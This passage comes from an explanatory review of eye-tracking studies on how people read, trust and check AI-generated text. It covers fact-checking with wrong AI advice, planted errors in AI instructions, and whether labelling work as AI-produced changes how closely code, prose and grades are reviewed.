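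The 14.8 seconds participants spent on the results are therefore a poor measure of verification. A participant who looked at a result may have been checking the summary, looking for something it left out, or reading down the page. With source links in place, some people might have checked there instead. Allawati and colleagues planted no errors in the summaries, so a participant who accepted a summary without checking it may have been right to do so.

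Participants' trust did not closely match where they spent their time. Fifteen of the 33 trusted the ordinary results more and 12 trusted the AI summary more, yet the group spent almost twice as long on the summary. Nearly all of those who trusted the AI mentioned its convenience. People who doubt AI in general do not necessarily spend their time on the alternative, particularly if it is ten links that they have to open one by one.

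Two features of the study limit what it can show about everyday searching. Allawati and colleagues left out health, medicine and politics to avoid making participants uncomfortable, but people might check more carefully on those topics. In pilot sessions, participants took longer when the researcher stayed in the room. She left the room for the main study, but participants still knew a device was recording their eyes, so people may well read less thoroughly at home.

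### Gaze and preference

AI companies train their models partly on people's choices between answers, so several research groups have tested whether gaze can predict these choices. People comparing two answers have more reason to read closely than people who want a quick fact. But a reader may choose an answer because it is clearer or more detailed and never notice that it contains a false date. If both answers contain the same mistake, her choice doesn't show whether she noticed it.

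In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 24 people with at least a master's degree. Each participant read pairs of short answers to 30 questions, rated each answer and chose the better one. Participants could skip questions they knew too little about, which reviewers at work can rarely do. The researchers describe the answers as AI-generated but also call the collection they came from "human-generated", so their results are better evidence about how gaze relates to preference than about AI prose.

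Participants spent slightly longer per word on the rejected answers. The average difference within a pair was about a fifth of the standard deviation of those differences (d ≈ 0.2). If the differences follow a bell curve, the rejected answer took more time per word in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original collection, not from the participants, so the link with a reader's own preference might be stronger or weaker.

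The eye tracker recorded no fixation on about half of the words, compared with the 30% that readers of English usually skip. People may skim even when they have to judge an answer, but the tracker may also have missed some of the shorter fixations. It took only 60 measurements a second, and the average first fixation it recorded on a word lasted 340 milliseconds, well above the usual 200 to 250.

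*Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 38 students taking degrees in English, none of them native speakers. Its dataset, GREAT, contains 487 usable readings of text pairs. Students spent an average of 21 seconds on a text of about 65 words, or roughly 180 words a minute. That is a normal speed for careful reading, so they probably did not skim. The texts fitted on one screen, and students had to grade both texts in a pair straight afterwards.

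He and colleagues then used three gaze measures to predict quality scores that other people had given the same texts. Together, the measures explained about 10% of the variation in the scores. In a separate test on the students' own strong preferences, adding gaze data to a text-based model raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 63.9%. Chang and colleagues found a similar result with their crowd workers. A text-only model predicted the preferred answer 55% of the time, and a model that also used gaze and mouse data did so 64% of the time.

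These gains are real but small, and the measures do not all point the same way.

| Study | People | Gaze measure | Where it was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | 24 | Time per word | Rejected answers |
| He and colleagues | 38 | Total fixation time | Lower-scored texts |
| He and colleagues | 38 | Time per pixel | Higher-scored texts |
| He and colleagues | 38 | Jumps back to earlier text | Higher-scored texts |
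| Chang and colleagues | 59 | Reading time and furthest point reached | Preferred answers |

Some of the disagreement comes from how reading time is measured. A person can spend more total time on an answer she likes, because she finishes it, but less time on each word. Even so, He and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile even with each other. They expected people to read good texts quickly, but time per pixel was higher for the better-scored texts. They interpret jumps back to earlier text as a sign of deeper engagement, although rereading can also be a sign of confusion.

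Someone who looks at an AI answer for a long time may therefore be enjoying it, struggling with it or doubting it. To find out whether errors in particular affect gaze, researchers have to compare gaze on true and false statements, which none of these three studies did.

### AI prose and human prose

If AI prose is unusually smooth, people might read it faster and less closely than human text, and so overlook more. The evidence so far does not support a large difference in reading speed, and the biggest comparison did not measure any new readers.

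For that comparison, Cekini and colleagues took 500 news articles and asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite each one with the same facts in different words. It refused four, which left 496 pairs. They estimated reading times with a second model, trained on recordings of people reading newspaper articles, a detective novel and encyclopaedic texts. This model predicted how long an average reader's eyes would rest on each word.

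The predicted time per word was 1.57% higher for the AI versions, at 233.4 milliseconds instead of 229.9. But the AI versions were 2.66% shorter, so the predicted time for a whole article was 1.19% lower, or about a second and a half less in two minutes. Relative to the variation between pairs, as in the calculation of d above, the difference is about 0.54 for time per word and 0.29 for total time. The differences are quite consistent across articles, but a reader would hardly notice them.

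The wording may explain this pattern. The AI versions used longer and rarer words, which usually slow readers down, but each word was also easier to predict from the ones before it, which usually speeds up reading. The two effects partly cancelled out.

Real readers might not show the same difference. On texts outside its training data, the prediction model was off by an average of 15 to 16 milliseconds per word, more than four times the gap between the human and AI versions. Random errors largely average out over 496 pairs, but a consistent error would not. Because the model was trained on data from people reading human prose, its predictions for AI prose could be consistently too high or too low. Cekini and colleagues say that studies with human participants are needed to confirm the result.

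*EMTeC* (2024) is a corpus of eye movements recorded from native English speakers as they read texts by three language models, ranging from poems and stories to summaries and news articles. Bolliger and Jäger (2025), in *Genre Matters*, found that the type of text strongly affected reading, even after they accounted for word length, frequency and predictability. Readers spent the most time on the words in poems and went back most often in them, and they read fiction and non-fiction fastest. How a model picked each next word made little difference overall.

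These findings about how people read different kinds of AI text are well supported. They don't show how reading AI text compares with reading human writing, because language models wrote every text in the corpus. The three models were also small and are now old, so a current chatbot's prose may be easier or harder to read.

The Danish study *RtR-AI* (2025) directly compared how people read AI-generated and human-written passages by tracking the eye movements of 13 readers. It reports significant differences in fixations between the AI and human texts, but also differences between individual authors. The difference between AI and human texts may therefore reflect the style of those particular passages and not a general property of AI writing.

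The small sample is another problem. With 13 readers, a simple comparison of each reader's averages on two kinds of text will be statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.6, three times the effect that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found for preference. If the true difference between AI and human prose is small, a study of this size will usually miss it, and will tend to exaggerate it when it does detect it.

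In sciencenews.dk's *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable*, Sofie Beier, one of the researchers, says that many people run their own writing through a language model to improve it, and that this "may affect the reader". Her team wanted to use AI-generated passages in a project on screens that adapt to people with impaired vision. It asked whether such passages could replace human-written ones, because even a small difference could distort an experiment.

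*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) reports that earlier studies have generally found that AI-generated news takes more mental effort to read, and that one eye-tracking comparison found longer fixations on AI text. In another experiment, readers did little better than chance at guessing whether a person or an AI system had written an article, yet software trained on their gaze and bodily signals could predict the source. Readers may respond to features of AI prose that they cannot name. Longer fixations are also common when words are rare, so these findings are not evidence that readers were checking the text.

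Any effect of AI authorship on reading speed is probably small compared with the effect of how a person chooses to read. The medical students in Soltan and colleagues' experiment covered more than twice as many words a minute when they skimmed as when they read for comprehension. By contrast, Cekini and colleagues' predictions for human and AI prose differ by less than 2%.

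## Do people's eyes respond when the AI text is wrong?

A reviewer can miss an error because she never looked at it, or because she looked at it and noticed nothing wrong. These two failures need different fixes. If the doctor skipped the sentence about the blood thinner, her clinic could highlight the medication list or give her more time. If she read the sentence and believed it, she would need a reason to doubt it or an easy way to compare it with the recording.

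Several research groups have tracked people's eyes while an AI system gave them wrong information. On average, people looked more when the information was wrong. But the time a person spent looking was a poor predictor of whether the wrong information misled them.

### Checking facts with right and wrong advice

In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to check facts while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Each person judged 12 claims as true or false, with supporting evidence on the same screen. The claims came from a public collection of questions that take some reasoning to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw no AI advice for four of the claims, correct advice for another four, and wrong advice for the rest.

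Sun and colleagues prepared correct and wrong advice for every claim, matched in length and format. The wrong version recommended the opposite answer. Differences in gaze are therefore unlikely to come from longer or clumsier wording. After each claim, participants rated their confidence and mental effort on seven-point scales. If they had seen advice, they also said whether it seemed correct, and they were often right.

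The researchers divided the screen into three areas of interest: the claim with its evidence, the advice, and the panel where people entered their ratings. For each area, they counted fixations and saccades and measured fixation duration, pupil width, and the time before the first look.

People looked at the claim and its evidence most when they had no advice. They made significantly fewer fixations and saccades there when the advice was correct, and a number in between when it was wrong. With wrong advice, their eyes also moved around more within the advice itself, and they took longest to turn to the rating panel. Advice thus replaced some of the reading people would otherwise have done, but less of it when the advice was wrong.

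| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Right answers | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Wrong advice did not make people's answers worse. The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance. Because every claim was either true or false, a wrong answer after wrong advice meant the person had agreed with the AI, and a wrong answer after correct advice meant they had rejected it. Participants agreed with wrong advice in 18% of cases, so they rejected it in 82% (the hit rate). They rejected correct advice in 23% of cases (the false-alarm rate). These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.7 and almost no response bias. As a group, participants would have done about as well if they had ignored the AI.

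People looked at the evidence more when the AI's advice was wrong, but they were not significantly less confident in their answers than when it was right. They were also more confident with wrong advice than with no advice.

Their eyes may have responded to the conflict between the advice and the evidence rather than to the error itself. When the AI was wrong, its advice contradicted the evidence, so anyone who had taken in both had a reason to look again. Correct advice next to misleading evidence might have the same effect. This matters for ordinary review because most AI drafts arrive without the evidence beside them.

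Sun and colleagues compared average gaze for each kind of advice, but they did not compare people who followed wrong advice with those who rejected it. They therefore could not tell whether people who were misled had skipped the evidence or misread it. They also had few such cases to study, because the 54 participants saw four pieces of wrong advice each and followed it only about 39 of 216 times (18%). Most participants were young women, and real AI errors are often subtler than a reversed answer.

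### Can gaze reveal effort or doubt?

If long looks at a text reliably meant doubt, software could use a reader's gaze to tell when she was struggling or accepting a statement too easily. Sun and colleagues tested how much can be learned from gaze by training seven kinds of statistical model on it. They trained each model on 53 participants, then used it to predict whether the remaining participant had reported high or low effort, reported high or low confidence, and answered correctly.

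The table shows the best result among the seven models. Each figure is the chance that a model would rank two cases in the right order, such as a high-effort answer above a low-effort one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Predicted from gaze alone | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low effort | 68% | 60% | 63% |
| High or low confidence | 70% | 69% | 65% |
| Right or wrong answer | 61% | 55% | 61% |

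Gaze predicted effort and confidence to some extent, but it predicted effort less well when people had advice. With advice, a long look at the evidence may mean that the claim is hard, that the person is checking the AI, or that they have noticed a conflict. Predictions of confidence were weakest when the advice was wrong, which is when a system designed to prevent over-reliance would need them most.

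Gaze predicted whether participants' answers were correct barely better than guessing on the measure in the table, which corrects for how often participants were right. Sun and colleagues conclude that gaze predicts correctness better than it predicts effort or confidence, because most of their models were right about 79% of the time. But participants answered about 79% of the claims correctly, so a model that always predicted a correct answer would be right just as often.

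Before the experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their age, education, experience with AI, and general trust in technology. Their answers predicted effort about as well as their gaze did. The best model using only the answers ranked effort correctly 68% of the time across all conditions, compared with 69% using only gaze and 79% using both. People differ in how they read and in how they use rating scales, so the same gaze pattern can go with different levels of effort in different people.

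### Doctors and unsafe doses

Intensive-care doctors showed a similar pattern in an earlier study that did not involve language-model text. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient. They examined the patient, read the chart and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed them recommended doses, some safe and some dangerous, that supposedly came from an AI system, along with four kinds of explanation. The doctors could then change their prescriptions.

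The doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. The doctors did not look significantly more at the explanations, although developers often promote explanations as a way for users to catch a system's mistakes. With so few doctors, the researchers could have missed a modest increase in attention to the explanations.

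The doctors chose a dose before seeing the advice, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure how far the advice moved them. A doctor who chose 100 millilitres an hour, saw a recommendation of 200 and settled on 150 would have moved halfway. As a group, the doctors looked harder at unsafe advice, but the researchers found no strong link between the number of fixations and the size of this shift, whether the advice was safe or unsafe.

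Another intensive care simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had similar results. Doctors gave unsafe advice more direct attention than safe advice, but their attention to the explanations did not differ. They stopped unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but not every time.

The doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study worked out their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they could compare the two. People who ask an AI system for help with an unfamiliar task usually have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

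### Wrong instructions beside a correct manual

In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna (Rejc, 2026), eighteen participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which shows text and images on top of the wearer's view of the room. They mixed coloured water using a small system of vessels and pumps, a stand-in for an industrial machine. A language-model assistant answered their questions in a chat window and aloud. A correct manual next to the chat window opened at the relevant page when the assistant replied.

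In the first of three tasks, Rejc planted errors in three of the 16 steps that the assistant explained:

- It said to fill the smaller vessel with plain water, when the manual said the larger one.
- It said to insert the sensors before putting on the lid, when the lid should have gone on first.
- It named pump 3 instead of pump 4.

All three wrong instructions sound reasonable, but a participant could catch each one by comparing it with the manual. Of the 18 participants, 11 followed at least one wrong instruction, and four of those followed all three. Participants acted on 21 of the 54 errors they faced, which is a catch rate of 61% if an error counts as caught when the participant did not act on it.

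Rejc found almost no relationship between how much people looked at the manual and how many errors they followed (a correlation of −0.10). We would expect a stronger negative correlation if people followed the errors because they didn't look at the manual. The 11 people who followed an error looked at the manual for an average of 333 seconds during that task, compared with 289 seconds for the seven who followed none, but that difference could be due to chance. With only 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.5 and 0.4, so the result does not rule out a sizeable link.

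Rejc treats time spent on the manual as a sign of verification, but people also consult a manual to find out what a part looks like or what comes next. The headset recorded gaze for the manual as a whole, not for single sentences, so someone could look at the manual for five minutes without comparing the pump numbers. Some people may have made the comparison and followed the assistant anyway. Rejc counts such cases as over-reliance but does not report how many there were. The assistant also gave spoken answers, so a participant could take in a wrong instruction without looking at the chat window.

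Rejc also gives figures for 18 other people who had done the same first task some months earlier with a fully correct assistant. They looked at the manual for an average of 151 seconds, while the people with the faulty assistant looked at it for 316 seconds, about twice as long. Some of the increase was probably because the task took longer when instructions were wrong, since time spent looking at the chat window also rose, from 224 to 336 seconds. But the manual's share of the combined time also grew, from 40% to 48%.

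In the last task, the assistant was correct for both groups, yet the gap remained. The manual's share was 36% in the earlier group and 47% in the group that had encountered errors. Perhaps the early errors made people wary for the rest of the session. But Rejc did not assign participants to the groups at random, so the second group may have preferred the manual from the start.

Trust was more closely related to over-reliance than gaze was. People who reported more trust in the AI after the first task had followed more of its errors (a correlation of 0.59). This may be because catching errors lowered people's trust, rather than because trust led people to follow errors. Before the task, trust was similar among people who would go on to follow an error (3.1 on a five-point scale) and those who would not (3.0). Afterwards, it had fallen to 2.9 in the first group and 2.2 in the second.

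Across the three tasks, people with more trust looked more at the chat window and less at the manual. These correlations were modest, at about 0.3 and −0.3 respectively. Their statistical significance is doubtful because the calculation seems to count each of the 18 people three times, once per task.

### When people have to find the evidence

In the experiments so far, the evidence was close at hand, but people who use a chatbot usually have to look for it. What they look at depends partly on the tools they have. In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) randomly assigned 96 students at a vocational college in China to find information using ChatGPT alone, ordinary web search alone, or both.

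The students spent up to 20 minutes on a workplace problem about after-sales rules in online shopping, then up to 10 minutes on a similar problem. The material contained conflicting or incomplete information, and the researchers told all the students to check relevant claims. An eye tracker measured how much of their fixation time fell on information about sources, such as web addresses, publishers, dates and citation links.

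| | ChatGPT only | Web search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fixation time on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Students who tried to cross-check a claim | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Students who revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Trust (1–5) | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Score on the second problem | 77 | 82 | 87 |

Total fixation time on the screen was about 18 minutes in every group, but students with only ChatGPT spent about two minutes on source information, compared with about five minutes for students with both tools. The ChatGPT-only students were also more likely to copy the AI's text directly (44% versus 13%).

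Much of this difference follows from the setup. Students with only ChatGPT could not open outside web pages, and they had no source information to look at when an answer displayed no sources. They could "cross-check" a claim only by asking ChatGPT for a second source, which is a much weaker check than comparing two independent websites. The low figures in the first column are therefore not evidence that these students were less willing to verify.

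The fairer comparison is between students who had both tools and those who had only web search, since both groups could open the same websites. The students with ChatGPT spent a larger share of their time on source information. A fluent AI answer need not stop people from checking, at least when someone has told them to check and they have the means. Ma and colleagues point out that students might not check without being told to.

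Students who looked more at source information also scored higher on the second problem, even after the researchers adjusted for which tools the students had used. Part of this link comes from the scoring itself, because graders rated source quality as well as accuracy. The researchers also did not count the errors in ChatGPT's answers, so we don't know how many there were to catch.

### Unseen errors and overlooked errors

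To separate errors that readers never looked at from errors they looked at but didn't report, researchers need to know where each error was on the screen, whether the reader looked at it, and whether she reported it. *Identifying Trends In How Readers Evaluate Generative AI Writing*, by Storrusten, Modyanova and McCrory, describes an experiment at Montana State University that could provide all of this information. Engineering students searched for errors in four papers, two by generative AI and two by a human author, while an eye tracker recorded their fixations on the errors. Seventeen students took part, but technical problems made the data from two of them unusable.

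The abstract describes this design but reports no results, such as a catch rate or the number of errors students never looked at. The students knew they were searching for errors, so the results would apply best to people who are already suspicious.

The AI papers would be hard to compare with the human ones in any case, because the writing can change how people read. According to sciencenews.dk, the Danish researchers who recorded 13 readers asked Microsoft's Copilot to imitate three famous authors, and they think the imitations took less mental effort to read than the originals. If the engineering students looked less at errors in the AI papers, smoother prose could be the reason. Two papers of each kind are too few to rule this out.

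An older dataset shows in more detail how people compare a statement with a source. *Eyes Show the Way* (Maharaj, Saxena and colleagues, 2023) recorded the eye movements of five people as they checked 500 short claims against passages of about 92 words. An earlier research team, not a chatbot, had made the claims by taking sentences from the passages and altering some of them by rule, for example by swapping a name or adding a "not". The five people pressed one key if a claim agreed with the passage and another if it did not.

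The five participants usually read the claim first and memorised it, or at least its names and numbers. Then they scanned the passage for a sentence with similar wording and read that sentence closely. On average, 78% of the fixation on a passage fell on one or two sentences, and most of its words received no fixation. This is an efficient way to check a claim, and much of the skipping did no harm because the other sentences were irrelevant. The researchers had told the participants to treat the task as searching and matching, so the pattern may be weaker in people who choose their own method.

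The method can miss an error when the claim and the passage use similar wording. One claim mentioned disputes over the "Marriage Protection Act", while the passage referred to the "Defense of Marriage Act". One of the five people judged that the two agreed, a mistake that Maharaj and colleagues attribute to the similar names. If this person followed the usual method, she found the right sentence and accepted a near match. Mistakes and disagreements were not rare in this task. Agreement among the five was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, even though the answer was always in a short passage in front of them.

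When the evidence is in view, people seem to miss many errors because they look without noticing. Rejc's participants followed wrong instructions even though they spent minutes on the correct manual, and the doctors who looked most at unsafe advice were not clearly better at resisting it. The proofreading research that Huang and Staub review also supports this, since readers often missed a repeated "the" even when they had looked directly at both words. That research is the firmest evidence of the three because it ties gaze to the exact words that were wrong.

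Not looking may account for more of the missed errors in everyday chatbot use. Some crowd workers in Chang and colleagues' study barely read the answers they had asked for, and the Chinese students who had only ChatGPT had few sources to look at. Neither study measured which errors people missed, so this is an inference from reading habits.

None of these samples is large enough to estimate what share of the missed errors participants never looked at. Even if Rejc's eye tracker had shown with certainty that participants never looked at half of the 21 errors they followed, the true share could still be between about 30% and 70%. The real uncertainty would be greater, because four people accounted for 12 of the 21. To estimate the share to within five percentage points, researchers would need nearly 400 misses. At the rate in Rejc's experiment, that would take about 330 people, each shown three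 errors.

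## Do reviewers look harder when told that AI produced the work?

A doctor who takes over a colleague's patient may not know that an AI scribe wrote the notes in the file. A label saying so would be easy to add and might make her read them more suspiciously. To test whether such labels work, researchers show people the same piece of work and vary only the stated author, so any consistent difference in behaviour should come from the label.

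The best-documented experiments of this kind concern computer code and student grades, not prose. They can show whether labeling work as AI-produced changes how people examine and correct it. But readers can't test prose for errors by running it, as programmers can with code.

### More time on labelled code

Khojah and colleagues asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, which came from pre-ChatGPT versions of two open-source projects. But in two of the files, one or two passages carried a label saying that a tool called CodeForgeAI had generated them. The researchers had invented the tool so that nobody would have prior experience with it. Each passage had a label for some participants but not for others.

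Before they started, participants heard that their imaginary employer allowed AI-generated code as long as programmers labelled it. They therefore had reason to believe that a person had written any unlabelled code.

Participants fixated longer on passages with a label. The estimated effect was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.56). Before allowing for differences between passages, that is about 39% more fixation time, plausibly 9% to 75%. The increase was larger for complicated code. A label added about five seconds (33%) to a six-line passage that usually took 15 seconds, and 15 seconds (60%) to a complex 25-line passage. It made almost no difference to very short passages.

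The length of participants' saccades (the eye's jumps from one point to another) did not change. The estimate was 0.01, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.10, so the true effect probably lies between 7% shorter and 11% longer jumps. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the label made people spend more time on the code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

### Does saccade length measure thoroughness?

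That conclusion depends on treating short saccades as a sign of thorough review. The reasoning is that reviewers who inspect code piece by piece move their eyes in short steps, while those who scan it make longer jumps as they skip parts.

Saccade length distinguishes skimming from reading fairly well, but in Strukelj and Niehorster's study, people who read prose thoroughly spent more time on the page without making shorter saccades. Khojah and colleagues found the same pattern for code labelled as AI-generated. People read code differently from prose, so the similarity is weak evidence, but the gaze data are compatible with a more thorough review.

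Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) interpreted short saccades in the opposite way in an earlier study of code review, *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*. They expected people who distrust code to search it more randomly and less efficiently, and so to make shorter saccades. On that view, shorter saccades over labelled code would be a sign of poor searching.

Saccade length also does not capture some kinds of checking. The label in Khojah and colleagues' experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used the prompt. Some read it first to learn what the code was for. Others treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between prompt and code to check that they matched. The researchers measured saccades only within each passage, so they did not capture these comparisons.

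The prompt also makes it harder to say why people spent more time. Only the labelled passages came with a prompt and coloured highlighting. Participants may have looked longer because the highlighting drew their attention or because the prompt gave them something to check the text against. A label that said only "AI-generated" might have a smaller effect.

In interviews, 20 participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 had adjusted their criteria based on their opinion of AI. Those who trusted it more tended to look for poor style, while those who trusted it less tended to check the logic. Many participants said they had reviewed the code labelled as AI-generated more carefully. Their employers' policies called for care with such code but did not specify what a careful review involves.

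The experiment cannot show whether the extra time helped, because Khojah and colleagues did not score whether participants found the faults planted in the code. They mention earlier research in which people who fixated longer on faulty code found more bugs, but those people may have looked longer because they had already found the bugs. In the studies of wrong AI advice by Nagendran and colleagues and by Rejc, looking time poorly predicted who would resist the advice.

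### Labels and bugs

Two smaller studies of code did measure how well reviewers judged it. Bertram and colleagues gave ten students six patches, which are proposed changes to a program, and randomly labeled each as the work of a person or an automatic repair tool. The students judged 65% of patches correctly when the label named the tool and 60% when it named a person. With either label, they took nearly six minutes per patch, and their eyes moved about equally far in each jump between points on the screen. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only about 30 judgments per label, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy.

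The label did change where the students looked. When they thought a machine had written the patch, they spent more time on the tests that check whether it works, and less on the code itself, than when they thought a person had written it. Khojah and colleagues provided no tests, so their participants could not shift their attention to tests.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, found that telling people AI had written the code helped. They asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and fix mistakes in three Java programs containing code by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Half knew that Copilot had written the code. The other 14 were not told, and 11 of them said afterwards that they had not realised it came from an AI tool.

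The informed group fixed 58% of the bugs and the uninformed group 45%. The informed group also fixated on the material for longer (254 seconds per task, compared with 207) and reported more effort. In this study, the label made people look longer and came with a higher catch rate, if fixing a bug counts as catching it.

The result is tentative. If the label had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up about 4% of the time, and Tang and colleagues tested many other differences, which makes a chance finding more likely. The informed group also seems to have used Copilot more often while making repairs, which may explain some of its advantage. Both groups knew that their job was to validate and repair the code, and they could run it to see what went wrong, whereas someone checking a letter or a summary has to find errors by reading and comparing.

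A label can also make people reject more work without helping them to judge it. *Biases and Differences in Code Review* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) found that the apparent author affected people's reviews even when the quality of the code was the same. According to Tang and colleagues' summary, reviewers were less likely to accept changes that seemed to come from a machine.

### Passages attributed to AI, a person or nobody

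An experiment on prose therefore has to count false alarms as well as the errors that readers catch. In *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, a doctoral dissertation in psychology, Flores Cruz (2026) counted both, using AI-generated explanatory passages that contained inconsistencies. Some were internal, which usually means that a statement contradicts another part of the text. Others were external, which usually means that a statement conflicts with what readers know about the world.

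In the first experiment, Flores Cruz told some participants that a person had written the passages, told others that AI had, and did not tell the rest who the author was. The stated author had no significant effect on hit rate, sensitivity (how well people told wrong statements from right ones) or response bias (how readily they flagged statements as wrong). In an exploratory analysis, reading comprehension and working memory predicted how well people detected errors.

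A non-significant result does not rule out a small effect. Still, this is the most direct test of an AI label on written text among these experiments, and it provides no evidence that the label made readers more accurate or more suspicious.

The second experiment varied reading speed instead of authorship, showing participants the words at 100, 300 or 600 words a minute. The slowest speed is less than half that of ordinary reading, and the fastest is faster than the medical students in Soltan and colleagues' study skimmed. The slowest group had a significantly higher hit rate than the fastest, but was also more willing to flag statements in general. Sensitivity did not differ significantly.

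If the hit rate rises while sensitivity stays the same, the false-alarm rate must rise too. The slow readers would then be like reader B in the earlier example, who caught more errors than reader A only because she flagged more overall.

Flores Cruz concludes that slower presentation helped readers detect inconsistencies. The hit rate did rise, but the experiment did not show that readers given more time were better at telling errors from correct statements. It did not rule this out either, and it would be surprising if people understood a text just as well at 600 words a minute as at 100.

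The speed at which the text appeared did not change participants' attitudes to AI. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), an online experiment with 297 people, found that the speed at which an AI writing tool produced text was correlated with how trustworthy people considered the tool and how good they thought the text was. Its participants were using the tool to write, however, so they may have had more reason to form an opinion of it than people looking for inconsistencies.

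### Grades attributed to AI or to a colleague

The largest experiment, which concerns grades, suggests that an AI label can make people correct errors less. It tests whether people act on an error when they can see the evidence of it, which Flores Cruz's experiments did not measure.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) surveyed 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in a subject close to her own, with a list showing which of its five answers were right. The exercise already had a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers were told that the grade came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI system. Each teacher then entered the grade she thought the exercise deserved.

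The 5 was always wrong. For some teachers, the student had four right answers and deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For others, the student had one right answer and deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the one the student deserved. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away.

| Error in the suggested grade | Average distance, colleague's grade | Average distance, AI grade | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
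|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI ended up further from the fair grade than those who thought it came from a colleague. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, it was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's distance from the fair grade. The paper's abstract reports the adjusted figure.

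Goulas and colleagues describe the teachers as more likely to let the harsh AI grade stand. But the figures are averages, so they don't show how many teachers left the 5 unchanged. A few more teachers may have kept it, or many may have raised it by slightly less.

The effect is also modest compared with the error that remained under either label. If nobody went below 5 or above 8, teachers removed about 54% of the error when they thought a colleague had made it and 47% when they thought AI had. Some of the remaining error may reflect a real difference of opinion, since a teacher might not weight all five answers equally. The researchers got similar results when they moved the fair grade up or down by one point.

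For lenient grades, the difference between the labels was small enough to be due to chance. The estimate is much less precise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. The two intervals alone therefore don't show that the direction of the error matters, but Goulas and colleagues did find a significant difference between harsh and lenient errors when they combined all the teachers in one analysis. Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, opens with the general claim that people are less likely to correct mistakes they attribute to AI, which the paper supports only for harsh grades.

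It is unclear why teachers deferred to the harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI's perceived ability accounts for 73% of the effect. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders, whether the grade was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have rated the grader to justify their choice.

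The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but was not clear among the others. These comparisons are uncertain because the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap. If the differences are real, people who are comfortable with AI tools are not necessarily the best choice to supervise those tools.

Teachers may behave differently when a real student's grade is at stake. The survey took about seven minutes, and the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. The list of right and wrong answers also made the error much easier to see than one in a real essay.

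People sometimes recognise an error but don't change their own judgment. In *EduPanel* (2026), which concerns videos instead of text, experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct ratings, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The study did not compare labels, but it shows that researchers can get different answers depending on whether they ask people to flag errors or watch what they change.

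### What a label can do

The experiments seem to contradict each other partly because they measure different steps of review. An AI label could make a reviewer look longer at a sentence without making her more likely to notice an error in it. She might also notice the error but decide that the AI was probably right.

| Study | Work reviewed | Comparison | Result with the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
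| Khojah and colleagues | Code | AI label or no label | Longer fixation, same saccade length, faults not scored |
| Bertram and colleagues | Code | Machine or person | More attention to tests, no clear change in accuracy |
| Tang and colleagues | Code | Informed or not | More bugs fixed |
| Flores Cruz | Prose | AI, person or no author | No significant change in hits, sensitivity or bias |
| Goulas and colleagues | Grades | AI or colleague | Harsh errors corrected less, no clear change for lenient ones |

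The tasks also differed in how people could check a suspected error. Tang and colleagues' programmers could run the code and see the instructions Copilot had followed. A reader who suspects an error in prose can check it against the rest of the passage and what she knows, but if neither settles the matter, more suspicion won't help her. This may be why a label helped people repair code but had no visible effect on reading, although the difference could also be due to chance, since Tang and colleagues' sample was small.

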